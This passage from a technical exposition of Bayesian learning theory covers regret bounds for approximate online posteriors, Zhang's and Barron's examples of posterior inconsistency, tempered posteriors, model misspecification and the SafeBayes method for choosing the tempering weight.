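Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2021), in *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy*, extend the correspondence to predicting the whole distribution of an output given an input. If the logarithm of the number of models needed to cover the class to accuracy δ grows like δ^(−p), the best worst-case KL risk is n^(−2/(p+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Setting p = 1/β gives the rate above. The theorem assumes that the true distribution is in the class and that the densities are bounded above, but they can be arbitrarily close to zero. A mixture over a finite cover, built from half the data and weighted with the other half, achieves the rate. The paper also describes natural settings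 in which maximum likelihood, which selects a single model, does worse.

### The price of an approximate posterior

In the sequence model, each coefficient has its own simple update, but in regression, a measurement at one point depends on all the coefficients, and the posterior correlates them. Exact Gaussian process updating takes O(t²) operations at round t, and so O(n³) over n rounds. When this is too slow, an online learner must forecast from an approximate posterior in every round.

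Ohn sums such a learner's loss over every forecast and measures its regret against a fixed target parameter. This total can be large even when the approximation is good at the final step. Suppose a learner with a uniform prior stores the tosses of a coin of bias 0.7 and updates only after the last one. The final posterior is exact, but every forecast was 0.5. Over a thousand tosses, this learner's expected regret is 82 nats, compared with 2.8 for one who updates after every toss. Much of the theory of approximate posteriors concerns a single sample size, so it does not rule out such behaviour.

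Ohn's bound, described in words earlier, uses two distances per round. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions over parameters is the smallest root-mean-square distance achievable by pairing draws from one with draws from the other. Let ρ_t be the distance from the exact posterior to the target, and a_t the distance from the approximate posterior to the exact one, each as a root mean square over the data. Then

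(approximate learner's expected regret) ≤ (exact learner's expected regret) + L Σ_t (ρ_t a_t + a_t²)

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to n − 1 and L is a constant.

The products come from an assumption that Ohn calls second-order predictive stability. Expected loss is lowest at the target and nearly flat around it. For squared distance, starting at distance ρ from the target and moving a further distance a away adds 2ρa + a², which is tiny when both ρ and a are small. Without this property, the extra regret could be as large as a multiple of Σ_t a_t. If ρ_t and a_t are both t^(−1/2), that sum grows like √n and is about 199 after 10,000 rounds, while the sum in Ohn's bound grows like ln n and is about 20. Most earlier general results for approximate online posteriors gave only √n growth.

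Stability requires a stochastic target, meaning one fixed parameter at which the expected gradient of the loss is zero in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. This rules out adversarial outcomes and a drifting target, so the stability guarantee does not hold for every sequence, as the exact mixture's guarantee does. Ohn also requires smooth losses without extreme values, and treats Gaussian regression separately because its outputs are unbounded.

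#### Projected Langevin sampling

Ohn first applies the bound to models with finitely many parameters, such as logistic regression, whose loss depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. An added penalty on the squared length of the weight vector makes the posterior narrow at the rate ρ_t² ≤ C/t for some constant C. To sample from the posterior, the algorithm repeatedly takes a small step down the gradient of the total loss, adds normal noise, and moves the result back if it leaves a bounded region. It runs until its output distribution is within about 1/t of the posterior in total variation, then projects the final point onto the region. This gives a_t² of order 1/t, so the extra regret is of order ln n, like the exact learner's regret.

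The theorem's assumptions are more restrictive than they look. Ohn treats each input as known before the round and requires the expected gradient of the penalised loss to vanish at the target for that input. The loss part of this gradient points along the input and the penalty part along the target, so unless the target is zero, they can cancel only if every input is parallel to the target. Independent random inputs would avoid this problem if the expectation averaged over them, as Ohn's general theorem allows. The target would then be the minimiser of the expected penalised loss.

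Running time is a further concern, because the number of steps per round is polynomial in t and the dimension, and each gradient involves all the past losses. Ohn calls the schedule conservative because the chain restarts in every round. The guarantee is for a learner who averages over the sampler's whole output distribution, and using a finite set of samples would add error.

#### Truncated posteriors

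The second application has infinitely many parameters and a memory problem. It uses an infinite collection of coins, where coin j appears with probability proportional to j^(−c) for some c > 1. In each round, the learner sees which coin is next and forecasts its toss. The coins' log odds satisfy a smoothness condition of order β, so rare coins are nearly fair, and the prior matches this.

The exact learner's regret is of order n^(1/ζ), where ζ = c + 2β + 1, but it must keep counts for every coin it has seen, about n^(1/c) of them. Ohn's truncated learner updates only the first m coins and leaves the others at their prior. Taking m of order n^(1/ζ) keeps the regret at the same order as the exact learner's. With c = 2, β = 1 and a million rounds, the exact learner keeps counts for about 1,000 coins and the truncated learner for about 16, ignoring constants. If m stays fixed while n grows, the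 bound includes a term proportional to n, because the truncated learner never learns about the other coins.

Ohn proves that no forecaster can improve on the order n^(1/ζ) over the whole class. The proof uses random signs on a block of coefficients, the same technique that gave the 12.2 nats above.

#### Sparse variational Gaussian processes

The third application is regression with a Gaussian process prior whose smoothness matches that of the true function. For functions of one variable, the exact learner's regret is again of order n^(1/(2β+1)). The approximate learner updates the distribution of only the first J coefficients and keeps the prior for the rest. Variational inference chooses the approximation from this restricted family, and each round's update takes on the order of J² operations.

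If J is at least of order n^(1/(2β+1)), the regret has the same order as the exact learner's. For β = 2 and n = 10,000, this gives J of about 6 and a total of about 400,000 operations, compared with 10¹² for exact updating, again ignoring constants. Ohn assumes that the smoothness exceeds the input dimension, which excludes the β = 1 curve of the earlier tables because the two are equal there.

The approximation can succeed even if its KL divergence from the exact posterior grows with the data. Ohn shows that the squared Wasserstein distance between the two is at most a multiple of this KL divergence times the largest posterior variance in any direction. That variance shrinks like 1/t, so the KL divergence can grow as fast as t^(1/(2β+1)) without changing the order of the regret.

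These guarantees concern orders of growth, so a learner could have several times the exact learner's regret and still satisfy them. For the last two methods, the learner must also know the number of rounds and the smoothness in advance. The sparse method also needs the right wave functions for the distribution of inputs. Ohn leaves open whether the bounds still hold when the learner must infer the prior's settings during the run. For the exact mixture, a prior over smoothness levels solves this problem.

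## A prior with a quarter of its mass on the truth that still fails

Prior mass near the truth keeps the Bayes mixture's total regret small, whatever the rest of the prior looks like. But at λ = 1 it does not guarantee that the posterior ends up near the truth. Zhang shows this with a prior that gives the true distribution a weight of 1/4, far more than any other model. The posterior still often gives more weight to a wrong model than to the true distribution.

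### A crowd of wrong models

Each observation is one of 2m points, and the truth gives all of them the same probability. The learner sees n observations, with m much larger than n². Besides the truth, the family contains 2ⁿ wrong models. Each is uniform on its own random half of the points, so it gives probability 1/m to m points and zero to the rest. The truth has prior weight 1/4, and the wrong models share the other 3/4 equally. With n = 20, there are 1,048,576 wrong models, each with weight about 0.0000007.

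This prior has excellent resolvability. Every wrong model rules out half of the points, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite and it contributes nothing to the closed form. The truth contributes 1/4, so n × r(1, n) is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, at every n. For a coin of unknown bias, the same quantity was more than twice as large after 1,000 tosses.

Each observation has probability 1/2 of falling outside a given wrong model's half, which eliminates that model. A wrong model survives all n observations with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, so on average one of them survives. The number of survivors is approximately Poisson with mean 1, so the probability that at least one survives is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Zhang proves a simpler lower bound of 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%, which holds for every n once m is large enough (600 is enough for n = 20).

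A survivor assigned each observation twice the probability that the truth did, so its likelihood is 2ⁿ times that of the truth. This cancels the factor 2⁻ⁿ in its prior weight, so the survivor has three times the posterior weight of the truth.

Zhang first states the example for the minimum description length method, which picks a survivor whenever there is one. The chosen model rules out half of all possible next observations, and its squared Hellinger distance from the truth is 0.59, the same as between the fair coin and the trick coin. Drawing the wrong models at random only simplifies the proof, since some fixed set of them must do at least as badly as the average draw.

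### Good forecasts until the last few rounds

With one survivor, the mixture gives each point in the survivor's half 1.75 times its true probability and every other point a quarter of it. The KL divergence of this forecast from the truth is

−½ ln 1.75 − ½ ln 0.25 ≈ 0.41 nats

The expected divergence after n observations, averaged over the possible numbers of survivors, is 0.23 nats. Twenty divergences of that size would add up to 4.6 nats, but the total regret cannot exceed ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

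Both are possible because the wrong models forecast well when averaged together. While thousands of them remain, each point lies in the supports of about half of them, so their average is almost exactly uniform. The average becomes uneven only when few are left. The table gives expected values for large n and m.

| Observations seen | Wrong models left | Total regret so far | Divergence of the next forecast |
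|---|---|---|---|
| n − 10 | 1,024 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| n − 5 | 32 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| n − 2 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| n | 1 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| n + 2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| n + 5 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| n + 10 | 0.001 | 1.38 | 0.004 |

The total tends to ln 4 because, once the last wrong model is ruled out, the mixture has assigned the data exactly a quarter of the probability that the truth assigned them. For n = 20, the first twenty forecasts have an average divergence of 0.016 nats, and the twenty-first has a divergence 14 times as large.

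Even while the forecasts are good, the posterior puts most of its weight on wrong models. That share stays near the prior's 75% for most of the run and still averages 51% after n observations. A learner who forecast with a single model drawn from the posterior would have infinite expected log loss from the first round.

### One prior that fails again and again

Zhang builds a new prior for each sample size, and each one fails only temporarily, because ten extra observations remove nearly every wrong model. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999), in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*, had already published a single prior whose posterior keeps failing as the data grow. The construction goes back to a 1988 technical report by Barron.

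The truth is the uniform density on the unit interval. Half of the prior weight goes to wrong densities, grouped into levels. Level N divides the interval into 2N² equal cells, and each of its densities equals 2 on half of the cells and 0 on the others. The total weight of level N is proportional to 1/N² and is split equally among its densities. The other half of the prior goes to a smooth family f_θ with θ between 0 and 1. The KL divergence of f_θ from the truth is θ, and the prior density of θ is proportional to e^(−1/θ).

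Every KL ball around the truth therefore has positive weight, and the resolvability r tends to zero. It falls slowly because the factor e^(−1/θ) leaves very little weight near θ = 0. The total n × r grows like 2√n and is about 205 nats at n = 10,000.

After n observations, roughly one in 2ⁿ of the densities at each level N ≥ n equals 2 at every data point. Each of these has 2ⁿ times the likelihood of the truth, so together the jumping densities give the data at least c/n times the truth's probability, for some constant c > 0. The smooth family gives the data only about e^(−2√n) times the truth's probability. Barron and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the posterior weight of the jumping densities comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often.

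The mixture predicts well here too. The jumping densities alone keep its total regret below about ln n + 3.2 nats for large n, or roughly 12 nats at n = 10,000. Bariletto and Walker (2025) point out in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* that the prior average of the jumping densities is exactly the uniform density. The resolvability total of 205 nats overstates the regret because it is computed from each density separately, and every jumping density has an infinite divergence.

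### Why a KL weight above 1 repairs the posterior

Under a tempered posterior, a survivor in Zhang's example has an advantage of 2^(n/λ) instead of 2ⁿ. Its prior weight has not changed. The odds of a survivor against the truth become

3 × 2^(−n(1 − 1/λ))

At λ = 2 the odds are 3 × 2^(−n/2), or 0.003 for n = 20. A smaller λ also works but needs more data. At λ = 1.1 they are 0.85 for n = 20 and 0.006 for n = 100.

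Zhang's Theorem 5.1 extends this to every prior. Write D_α for the Rényi divergence of order α. In its simplest case, the theorem bounds the distance of the tempered posterior's models from the truth, for any λ > 1:

E[posterior average of D_{1−1/λ}(q‖p_θ)] ≤ r(λ, n)

The proof again uses the duality between fit and KL penalty. Take any loss ℓ_θ(x) and set

f(θ) = −Σᵢ ℓ_θ(Xᵢ) − n ln E_q[e^(−ℓ_θ(x))]

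For each fixed θ, the expected value of e^(f(θ)) over independent data is 1, because the second term cancels the expected value of the first exponential. So E_π[e^f] also has expected value 1, and by Jensen's inequality the expected value of its logarithm is at most zero. For any weighting w, even one that depends on the data, E_π[w f] − D(wπ‖π) is at most that logarithm, so its expected value is also at most zero.

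Now choose ℓ_θ = (1/λ) ln(q/p_θ). The second term of f becomes n D_{1−1/λ}(q‖p_θ)/λ, and the remaining terms equal −1/λ times the objective J(w). Rearranging gives

E[w-average of D_{1−1/λ}(q‖p_θ)] ≤ (1/n) E[J(w)]

The tempered posterior minimises J, so the expected value of J at the tempered posterior is at most n × r(λ, n), as for the mixture at λ = 1.

The same inequality explains the failure at λ = 1, where the divergence on the left has order 0. This divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that p_θ gives to the outcomes the truth allows. It is zero for every wrong model in the example, so the inequality holds trivially.

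At λ = 2 the order of the divergence is ½, and D_½ is at least the squared Hellinger distance. For n = 20 in Zhang's example, the bound is 0.139 and the posterior average of D_½ is 0.002. The full theorem covers every order from 1 − 1/λ up to but excluding 1. Its constant grows as the order approaches 1, where the divergence becomes KL, and also as λ approaches 1. For λ between 1 and 2, the bound on D_½ is r(λ, n)/(λ − 1), so at λ = 1.1 it is ten times the resolvability.

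The theorem also covers the prior of Barron and colleagues, for which r(λ, n) is about 2√(λ/n). The tempered posterior's squared Hellinger distance from the truth therefore shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2). *Bayesian fractional posteriors* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang, 2016) also observes that tempering restores convergence in this example. It gives a rate of n^(−1/3) for the distance itself, but a prior weight of about e^(−1/ε) within KL divergence ε of the truth gives n^(−1/4).

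### How tightly the tempered posterior concentrates

A bound on an average leaves open how much posterior weight lies far from the truth. Zhang's Corollary 5.1 gives an exponentially small answer in terms of the critical prior-mass radius ε*. At λ = 2, for any t ≥ 0 and with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the models with

D_½(q‖p_θ) ≥ (4ε* + 2t)/δ

have a total posterior weight of at most 1/(1 + e^(nt/2)).

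Applying Markov's inequality to Theorem 5.1 would show only that the far models probably have less than half of the posterior weight. Zhang gets a stronger bound by first multiplying the prior weight of every model near the truth by e^(−nt/2) and rescaling, which raises the resolvability by at most t. Markov's inequality then shows that, even with this prior, the far models probably have no more posterior weight than the near ones. Going back to the original prior multiplies the posterior odds in favour of the far models by e^(−nt/2).

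The corollary's constants are loose. For the normal family with unknown mean, a uniform prior on the unit interval and 100,000 observations, it guarantees with probability at least 90% that 99.9% of the tempered posterior lies within 0.15 of the true mean, while the posterior's standard deviation is 0.0045.

Bhattacharya and colleagues prove a similar theorem for data that need not be independent or identically distributed, and their only condition on the prior is again that it puts enough mass near the truth. This allows heavy-tailed priors, which the usual theorems for the ordinary posterior exclude, and removes the need to measure the size of function classes for which this is difficult, such as convex functions of several variables. Their bound on the Rényi divergence contains a factor of 1/(1 − 1/λ), which rises from 2 at λ = 2 to 11 at λ = 1.1.

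### Removing the extra logarithm

For smooth families, the resolvability bound exceeds the correct 1/n rate by a factor of ln n, because it counts the information needed to locate the truth within the whole prior, even though after n observations the data have already ruled out most of the prior mass.

Zhang removes the logarithm with a localised resolvability. He states it for minimum description length and notes that a Bayesian version exists. His general theorem gives

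E[posterior average of D_{1−1/λ}] ≤ (2λ/n) ln(A/B)

A = E_π[exp(−n D_{1−1/λ}(q‖p_θ)/(2λ))]

B = E_π[exp(−n D(q‖p_θ)/λ)]

B is the average from the ordinary closed form. A would be 1 without localisation, but here f subtracts only half of the n ln E_q term, so the expected value of e^f is exp(−n D_{1−1/λ}/(2λ)) instead of 1. Models far from the truth therefore contribute almost nothing to A. In a smooth family with d parameters, A and B both shrink like n^(−d/2), so their ratio approaches a constant and the bound is of order 1/n.

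For the normal mean with λ = 2, the ratio is 2 and the bound is 2.8/n for all large n. Without localisation, the bound is 4.4/n after a thousand observations and 11.3/n after a million. The true value is 0.75/n.

### What the ordinary posterior needs besides prior mass

The wrong models in Zhang's example do harm because there are enough of them for one to fit the sample by luck. Theorems for λ = 1 therefore require a limit on the effective size of the family.

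Zhang measures size with the upper-bracketing radius. For a group of models, take the highest density that any member gives to each outcome. The area under this envelope is at least 1, and the radius is the excess over 1. A single model has radius zero, and a group of similar models has a small one. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of groups of radius at most ε that cover the family. The ordinary posterior then satisfies

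E[posterior average of D_½(q‖p_θ)] ≤ 2r(1, n) + min_ε [(ln N(ε))/n + ln(1 + ε)]

For the normal mean with a uniform prior and n = 1,000, a group of means with width h has a radius of 0.4h. With about 400 groups, the second term is 0.007 and the total bound is 0.012, while the actual value is 0.0005.

In Zhang's example, the second term never shrinks as n grows. If every model forms its own group, ln(2ⁿ + 1)/n is about ln 2. If all the models form one group, the envelope gives probability 1/m to each of the 2m points, so its total is 2 and ln(1 + ε) is again ln 2. Since D_½ between the truth and a wrong model is also ln 2, every posterior satisfies the bound.

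A refined version of the bound weights the groups by their prior probability, which allows an infinite list of models if the prior weights fall fast enough. If the k-th model has weight 2^(−k), the expected posterior average of D_½ is at most 4r(1, n) + 1.6/n. The weights do not fall this way when 3/4 of the prior is spread evenly over 2ⁿ models. Zhang's Corollary 5.2 uses the refined bound to show that the ordinary posterior concentrates at the rate set by ε* if a critical radius, built from the group sizes and their prior weights, is of the same order or smaller.

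Barron and colleagues' theorem similarly requires the prior to give at most exponentially small weight to densities outside a set that a limited number of envelopes can cover. This excludes a prior with too much weight on rough densities, which can jump up at each data point and down in between.

Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart (2000), in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, replace envelopes with statistical tests. For a target distance ε, they require three things:

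- the prior weight near the truth is at least e^(−Cnε²) for some constant C
- all but an exponentially small part of the prior lies in a set 𝒫ₙ
- no more than e^(nε²) models in 𝒫ₙ can be pairwise ε apart, in Hellinger distance for example

A test of the truth against one small ball of distant models errs with probability exponentially small in nε². If at most e^(nε²) balls cover the distant models, the combined tests still rarely err, so they can distinguish the truth from all of these models at once. In Zhang's example, the 2ⁿ wrong models are nearly all far apart, so the third requirement forces ε² ≥ ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Their squared distance from the truth is only 0.59, so the guarantee does not rule them out.

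Ghosal and colleagues count a model as near the truth only if both the KL divergence and the average squared log ratio are small. Zhang requires only a small KL divergence. Kleijn and Zhao (2013), in *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate*, also drop the squared log ratio requirement, under a mild integrability condition, and treat a heavy-tailed parametric family in which no prior can meet the stricter version. Ghosal and colleagues' 2000 paper also has a local version of its theorem, which counts models in shells around the truth and so removes the logarithm in finite dimensions.

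### What holds without the extra conditions

Zhang's bound on the mixture's error for a fixed event needs only a small resolvability, and it gives 0.05 for his example at n = 1,000. Schwartz proved the basic result, weak convergence, in the 1960s. If every KL ball around the truth has positive prior weight, the posterior concentrates in every weak neighbourhood of the truth. Such a neighbourhood contains the models that give nearly the right averages for a given finite set of bounded, continuous functions.

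Weak convergence can hold here because a wrong model assigns nearly the correct probability to any event that does not depend on the data. Suppose m is a million. The true probability of the first million points is 0.5, and the probability a survivor assigns them typically differs from that by about 0.0004. The survivor gives its own support probability 1 instead of 0.5, but nobody could have specified that event before seeing the sample.

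Whether weak consistency is enough depends on the purpose. *Topics in Nonparametric Bayesian Statistics*, an older review that went online in 2026, judges it sufficient for most statistical and decision problems and calls the stronger conditions perhaps rather harsh. For Pólya trees, a common class of priors, Barron and colleagues' condition fixes the fine details of the density almost completely before any data arrive. But a learner who needs the density itself, for example to compute likelihood ratios, cannot rely on weak convergence, because the density of a survivor here is either twice the true value or zero at every point.

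### The argument over tempering

Zhang concludes that the ordinary posterior depends on the whole prior, including parts far from the truth, while for λ > 1 only the prior near the truth matters. Even with a quarter of the prior mass on the true model, the ordinary posterior can fail because the rest of the prior was chosen carelessly. Zhang therefore regards λ > 1 as much safer for anyone who does not fully understand the prior.

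The best reply is that such priors do not arise by accident. According to Bariletto and Walker, Barron's example is the only known failure in Hellinger distance when every KL ball around the truth has positive prior weight. They show that, when likelihood ratios stay suitably bounded, such a failure can occur only if the posterior repeatedly puts weight on models whose likelihood exceeds the truth's by a factor of about e^(γn) for some γ > 0. The prior weight of those models must be about e^(−γn) at the same sample sizes. The surviving models in Zhang's example fit this description with γ = ln 2. Because the relation involves the true distribution, a statistician would have to know the truth to build the prior. Barron's posterior concentrates correctly at every density in its family except the uniform one.

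That result concerns a fixed prior as the data grow without limit, so it does not rule out Zhang's example, which uses a single sample size and a family with about as many models as the data can distinguish. Anyone who enlarges the family as the sample grows should check the size conditions, which hold for smooth parametric families and for the Gaussian process priors discussed earlier.

Some natural priors do fail, but usually for a reason that shows up in the resolvability. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) disputes the common belief that inconsistency occurs only in contrived cases, and credits Ferguson and colleagues with a special case of its example. The example's prior puts half its weight on a single continuous distribution H and the other half on a Dirichlet process centred on H, whose draws are discrete distributions. Data from a continuous distribution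 never repeat a value, which is very improbable under the Dirichlet process. With its concentration parameter at 1, the process gives n distinct values 1/n! of the probability density that H gives them. The posterior therefore settles on H even when the data come from a different continuous distribution. In that case no small KL ball around the truth has positive prior weight, so the resolvability does not tend to zero. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* also warns that inconsistency is not confined to artificial examples, and cites a naturally motivated binary regression problem.

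A second reply is that the ordinary posterior is right if the learner believes the prior. When the truth is a random draw from the prior, Ghosal and colleagues note, the ordinary posterior is its conditional distribution given the data, whereas a tempered posterior is not. In Zhang's example, such a learner thinks that one of the half-support models is true with probability 3/4, so odds of 3 to 1 for a lone survivor are correct. Tempering helps if the model with prior weight 1/4 is true, but it increases regret if a half-support model is. In the latter case, with n = 20, the ordinary mixture identifies the true model after about 20 observations, with a total regret of 14 nats, while a learner using λ = 2 needs almost twice as many observations and has a regret of about 25 nats.

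For smooth families, tempering hardly affects prediction. With a normal mean and a flat prior, the expected divergence of the next forecast after ten observations is 0.0477 nats at λ = 1 and 0.0495 at λ = 2. Tempering has a larger effect on uncertainty estimates, because it multiplies the posterior variance by λ. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for sparse generalized linear models* (2026) finds that, under its conditions, intervals from the ordinary posterior cover the true parameter at the nominal rate, while those from every fixed λ above 1 cover it too often. At λ = 2, a 95% interval covers the truth about 99.4% of the time in large samples. Dividing its width by √2 restores 95% coverage, but the narrower interval contains 83% of the tempered posterior's probability.

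Recent work also uses tempering to prove results that would be difficult for the ordinary posterior. *Leveraging tails for adaptation* (2026) derives concentration rates for tempered posteriors over neural networks with more parameters than the data require. For a fixed prior scale, the rate is slower than the best possible rate by a power of n, and the gap shrinks as the tails of the prior on the weights get heavier.

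Theorems for a fixed λ give no rule for choosing it, and many practitioners choose it from the data. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) study this practice in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, where the likelihood is raised to the power α = 1/λ. They show that the posterior is approximately normal in large samples if λ grows more slowly than n, but its mean matches the maximum likelihood estimate to within sampling error only if λ grows more slowly than √n.

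Estimating a normal mean under a standard normal prior shows where the second threshold comes from. The prior pulls the tempered posterior's mean towards zero by a fraction of about λ/n. If the true mean is 1 and n = 10,000, then λ = 100 shifts the estimate by about 0.01, which is one standard error. With a larger λ, the shift exceeds the standard error.

Ray and colleagues compared five tuning methods on simulated linear regressions with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 observations. Two of them, leave-one-out cross-validation of the point estimate and the SafeBayes algorithm, chose powers that approached a constant. When the model omitted a relevant variable, the power chosen by Bayesian cross-validation instead fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. The data then counted as a bounded number of observations however large n was, and a posterior tempered that heavily does not concentrate.

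## When no model in the family is true

Zhang's definition of resolvability does not require the truth to belong to the model family. If the truth lies outside the family, the learner can still aim for the closest model, and the guarantee on total log loss holds almost unchanged. However, the posterior can put its weight on models much worse than the closest one, even when the prior favours the closest one.

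### The floor under the resolvability

Write D* for the smallest KL divergence from the truth to any model the prior covers, and p* for the model that attains it. No reweighting of the prior can have an average divergence below D*, so the resolvability splits into a floor and a remainder:

r(λ, n) = D* + inf_w {E_π[w(θ)(D(q‖p_θ) − D*)] + (λ/n) D(wπ‖π)}

The remainder falls to zero as n grows if, for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive weight to the models whose KL divergence from the truth is within ε of D*. In the earlier example of a fair coin and a prior on biases from 0.6 to 1, D* = 0.0204. Of the 26 nats that learner lost over a thousand tosses, about 20 came from the floor of D* per toss and about 6 from finding the best coin in the family. After ten thousand tosses, the two amounts are 204 and 8 nats.

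The mixture's regret against p* depends only on the remainder:

E[mixture's total loss − total loss of p*] ≤ n(r(1, n) − D*)

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, trace this result to Barron's 1998 paper and stress that it assumes little beyond independent data and prior mass near p*. In their regression models, the right side grows like ln n.

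In smooth families with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior usually concentrates around p* as well. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews theorems in which it approaches a normal distribution centred on the parameter of p*, but with the wrong width. Suppose the models are normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown mean, while the data have variance 4. The posterior's standard deviation is 1/√n and the sample mean's is 2/√n, so a 95% interval contains the true mean in only 67% of samples. Setting λ = 4 corrects the width. If the data had variance ¼, the interval would be too wide, and λ = ¼ would correct it. With several parameters, Jewson notes, a single λ generally cannot correct all the widths.

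The model closest in KL divergence can also be a poor target. If 99% of observations lie near 0 and 1% near 100, the closest normal model has mean 1, which describes neither group. Jewson surveys methods that replace log loss with a loss less sensitive to outliers and keep the KL penalty.

### Forecasts better than any single model's

When the family doesn't contain the true model, a mixture can beat p*, the best model in the family, on average, although no forecaster can beat the true model on average. For example, suppose a learner predicts tosses of a fair coin using two models with equal prior weight, one giving heads a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.7. Over a thousand tosses, each model has an expected regret of 87 nats against the truth, while the mixture has 77. The mixture does better because chance runs make one model fit better for a while, and the mixture's forecasts shift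 towards that model.

Total log loss is also a code length, so Grünwald and van Ommen use the term hypercompression for cases where the mixture has a lower total loss than p* on the observed data. If the data came from a model drawn from the prior, the mixture's loss would be lower than that model's by K nats or more with probability at most e^(−K). A large gap is therefore strong evidence that the model or the prior is wrong.

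Such a lead also reduces the posterior weight of the best model. If p* has positive prior weight and the mixture is 30 nats ahead of it, the posterior weight of p* is its prior weight divided by e³⁰, or about 10¹³. The total-loss bound allows this because it limits only how far the mixture can fall behind.

Hypercompression can persist only if some average of the models is closer to the truth than p* is. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "bad" misspecification. It cannot happen in a family that already contains all its averages, such as the coins with biases from 0.6 to 1. Linear regression with normal noise is not such a family. Averaging two sets of coefficients gives another set, but averaging two normal forecasts with different means gives a distribution that is not normal and often has two peaks.

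### Regression with noiseless points

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment uses data with 50 inputs per observation. Each observation is "easy" with probability 1/2, meaning that all its inputs and its output are 0. Otherwise the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the output is 0.1 times the sum of the first four plus normal noise of variance 1/20. The learner averages over linear models with 0 to 50 inputs. The models' only false assumption is that the noise variance is the same for all observations.

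The best model in the family uses the first four inputs with the correct coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two kinds of point. Its mean squared error is 0.025, compared with 0.045 for a forecaster who always says 0. (The easy outputs have no noise at all, so every model's KL divergence from the truth is infinite. Differences in expected log loss between models are still finite, and the bound on regret against p* uses only those.)

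Over 30 runs, the ordinary posterior performed "dismally", in the paper's word. It favoured models with too many inputs, had a high squared error and underestimated that error. In one run that the paper examines closely, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best model after about 90 observations, and the lead began to shrink at about 100. By then the sample held about 50 noisy points, and the largest model could no longer pass through all of them. With 100 inputs, recovery took much longer. When the noise variance was constant, the ordinary posterior did very well with either number of inputs.

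The easy points cause the problem. A model that overfits the noisy points has a very small noise variance. At the easy points, the overfitted models all correctly put most of their probability near 0. Elsewhere they disagree, so the mixture gives narrow forecasts where the data have no noise and wide forecasts where they do, which no single model can do. A forecaster with variance 1/80 at the easy points and 1/20 at the others would gain exactly 0.25 nats per observation over the best model. But the mixture's low log loss does not ensure that its mean forecast of the output is accurate, because log loss and squared error rank forecasts the same way only within the family.

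Adding a little noise to the easy points weakened the effect but did not remove it. Changing the prior rarely helped. Grünwald and van Ommen also cite a preliminary study by de Heide, in which ordinary Bayes overfitted daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution data from London. Tempering did substantially better on both.

### SafeBayes

A KL weight above 1 repairs the regression posterior, but the right weight depends on the unknown truth. SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, chooses it from the data as follows:

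1. Take a grid of weights. The experiments used 25 values from λ = 1 to λ = 256, each about 1.26 times the last.
2. For each weight, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Record the average log loss of the individual models under that posterior, which is the expected loss of a learner who draws one model at random.
4. Choose the weight with the smallest total.

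The third step uses the average loss of a model drawn at random from the posterior, because the mixture's loss rewards hypercompression. With half the weight on the 0.3 coin and half on the 0.7 coin, the mixture loses 0.693 nats on every toss, while a randomly drawn coin loses 0.780 on average. A low score in SafeBayes therefore requires individual models that predict well. A second version scores a single model whose parameters are the posterior averages.

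In an example with polynomial inputs and 100 observations, SafeBayes chose λ ≈ 2.5. In the main experiment, both versions of SafeBayes needed about twice as much data to reach a given squared error as they did with a correct model, which is reasonable when half of the points carry almost no information. With the correct model, they did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. Estimating λ as another unknown by the usual Bayesian method failed, because that method minimises the mixture's loss.

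In the longer first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) conclude that ordinary Bayes is fine if low log loss is the only goal. Tempering helps with squared error and with judging one's own accuracy. According to their supplementary material, there are some misspecification problems that neither tempering nor SafeBayes can handle.

### When tempering provably works

The proof requires a KL weight λ for which every model in the family satisfies

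E_q[(p_θ(x)/p*(x))^(1/λ)] ≤ 1

Multiplying the true density q by the ratio inside the brackets gives a new family, q_θ = q (p_θ/p*)^(1/λ). Under the condition, each q_θ has total probability at most 1, and any shortfall can be assigned to an outcome that never occurs. At p* the ratio is 1, so the new family contains the true density. The ordinary posterior over the new family equals the tempered posterior over the old one, because q cancels. The theorems for families that contain the truth then apply, with the prior-mass and size conditions of the previous section. The divergence bound grows in proportion to λ, so convergence takes longer by a constant factor.

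The threshold for λ depends on the true distribution. Suppose the true bias is 0.55 and the models are the 0.3 and 0.7 coins, so that p* is the 0.7 coin. At λ = 1 the expected ratio for the 0.3 coin is 0.55 × 3/7 + 0.45 × 7/3 = 1.29, which exceeds 1. It falls to 1 at λ = 4.2, or at λ = 21 if the true bias is 0.51. With only two models the ordinary posterior would eventually find the better coin, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition matters when there are many bad models, because their average likelihood ratio can then grow with the data even though each one's typical ratio shrinks.

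In the regression experiment, if the learner fixes the noise variance at 1/40, the condition holds when λ is at least 2, which is the ratio of the noisy points' variance to the model's. If the learner must also infer the variance, models with extremely small variances violate the condition at the noiseless points for every λ, so a proof would need a lower limit on the variance.

The convergence theorem for SafeBayes, also from 2012, assumes that no two models' densities differ by more than a fixed factor and that the prior puts enough mass near p*. Under these assumptions, the average of the posteriors from all rounds, at the chosen λ, concentrates on models whose divergence is arbitrarily close to D*. Regression with normal noise violates the first assumption, so the evidence for SafeBayes in that setting is experimental.

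### Noisy labels and the KL weight

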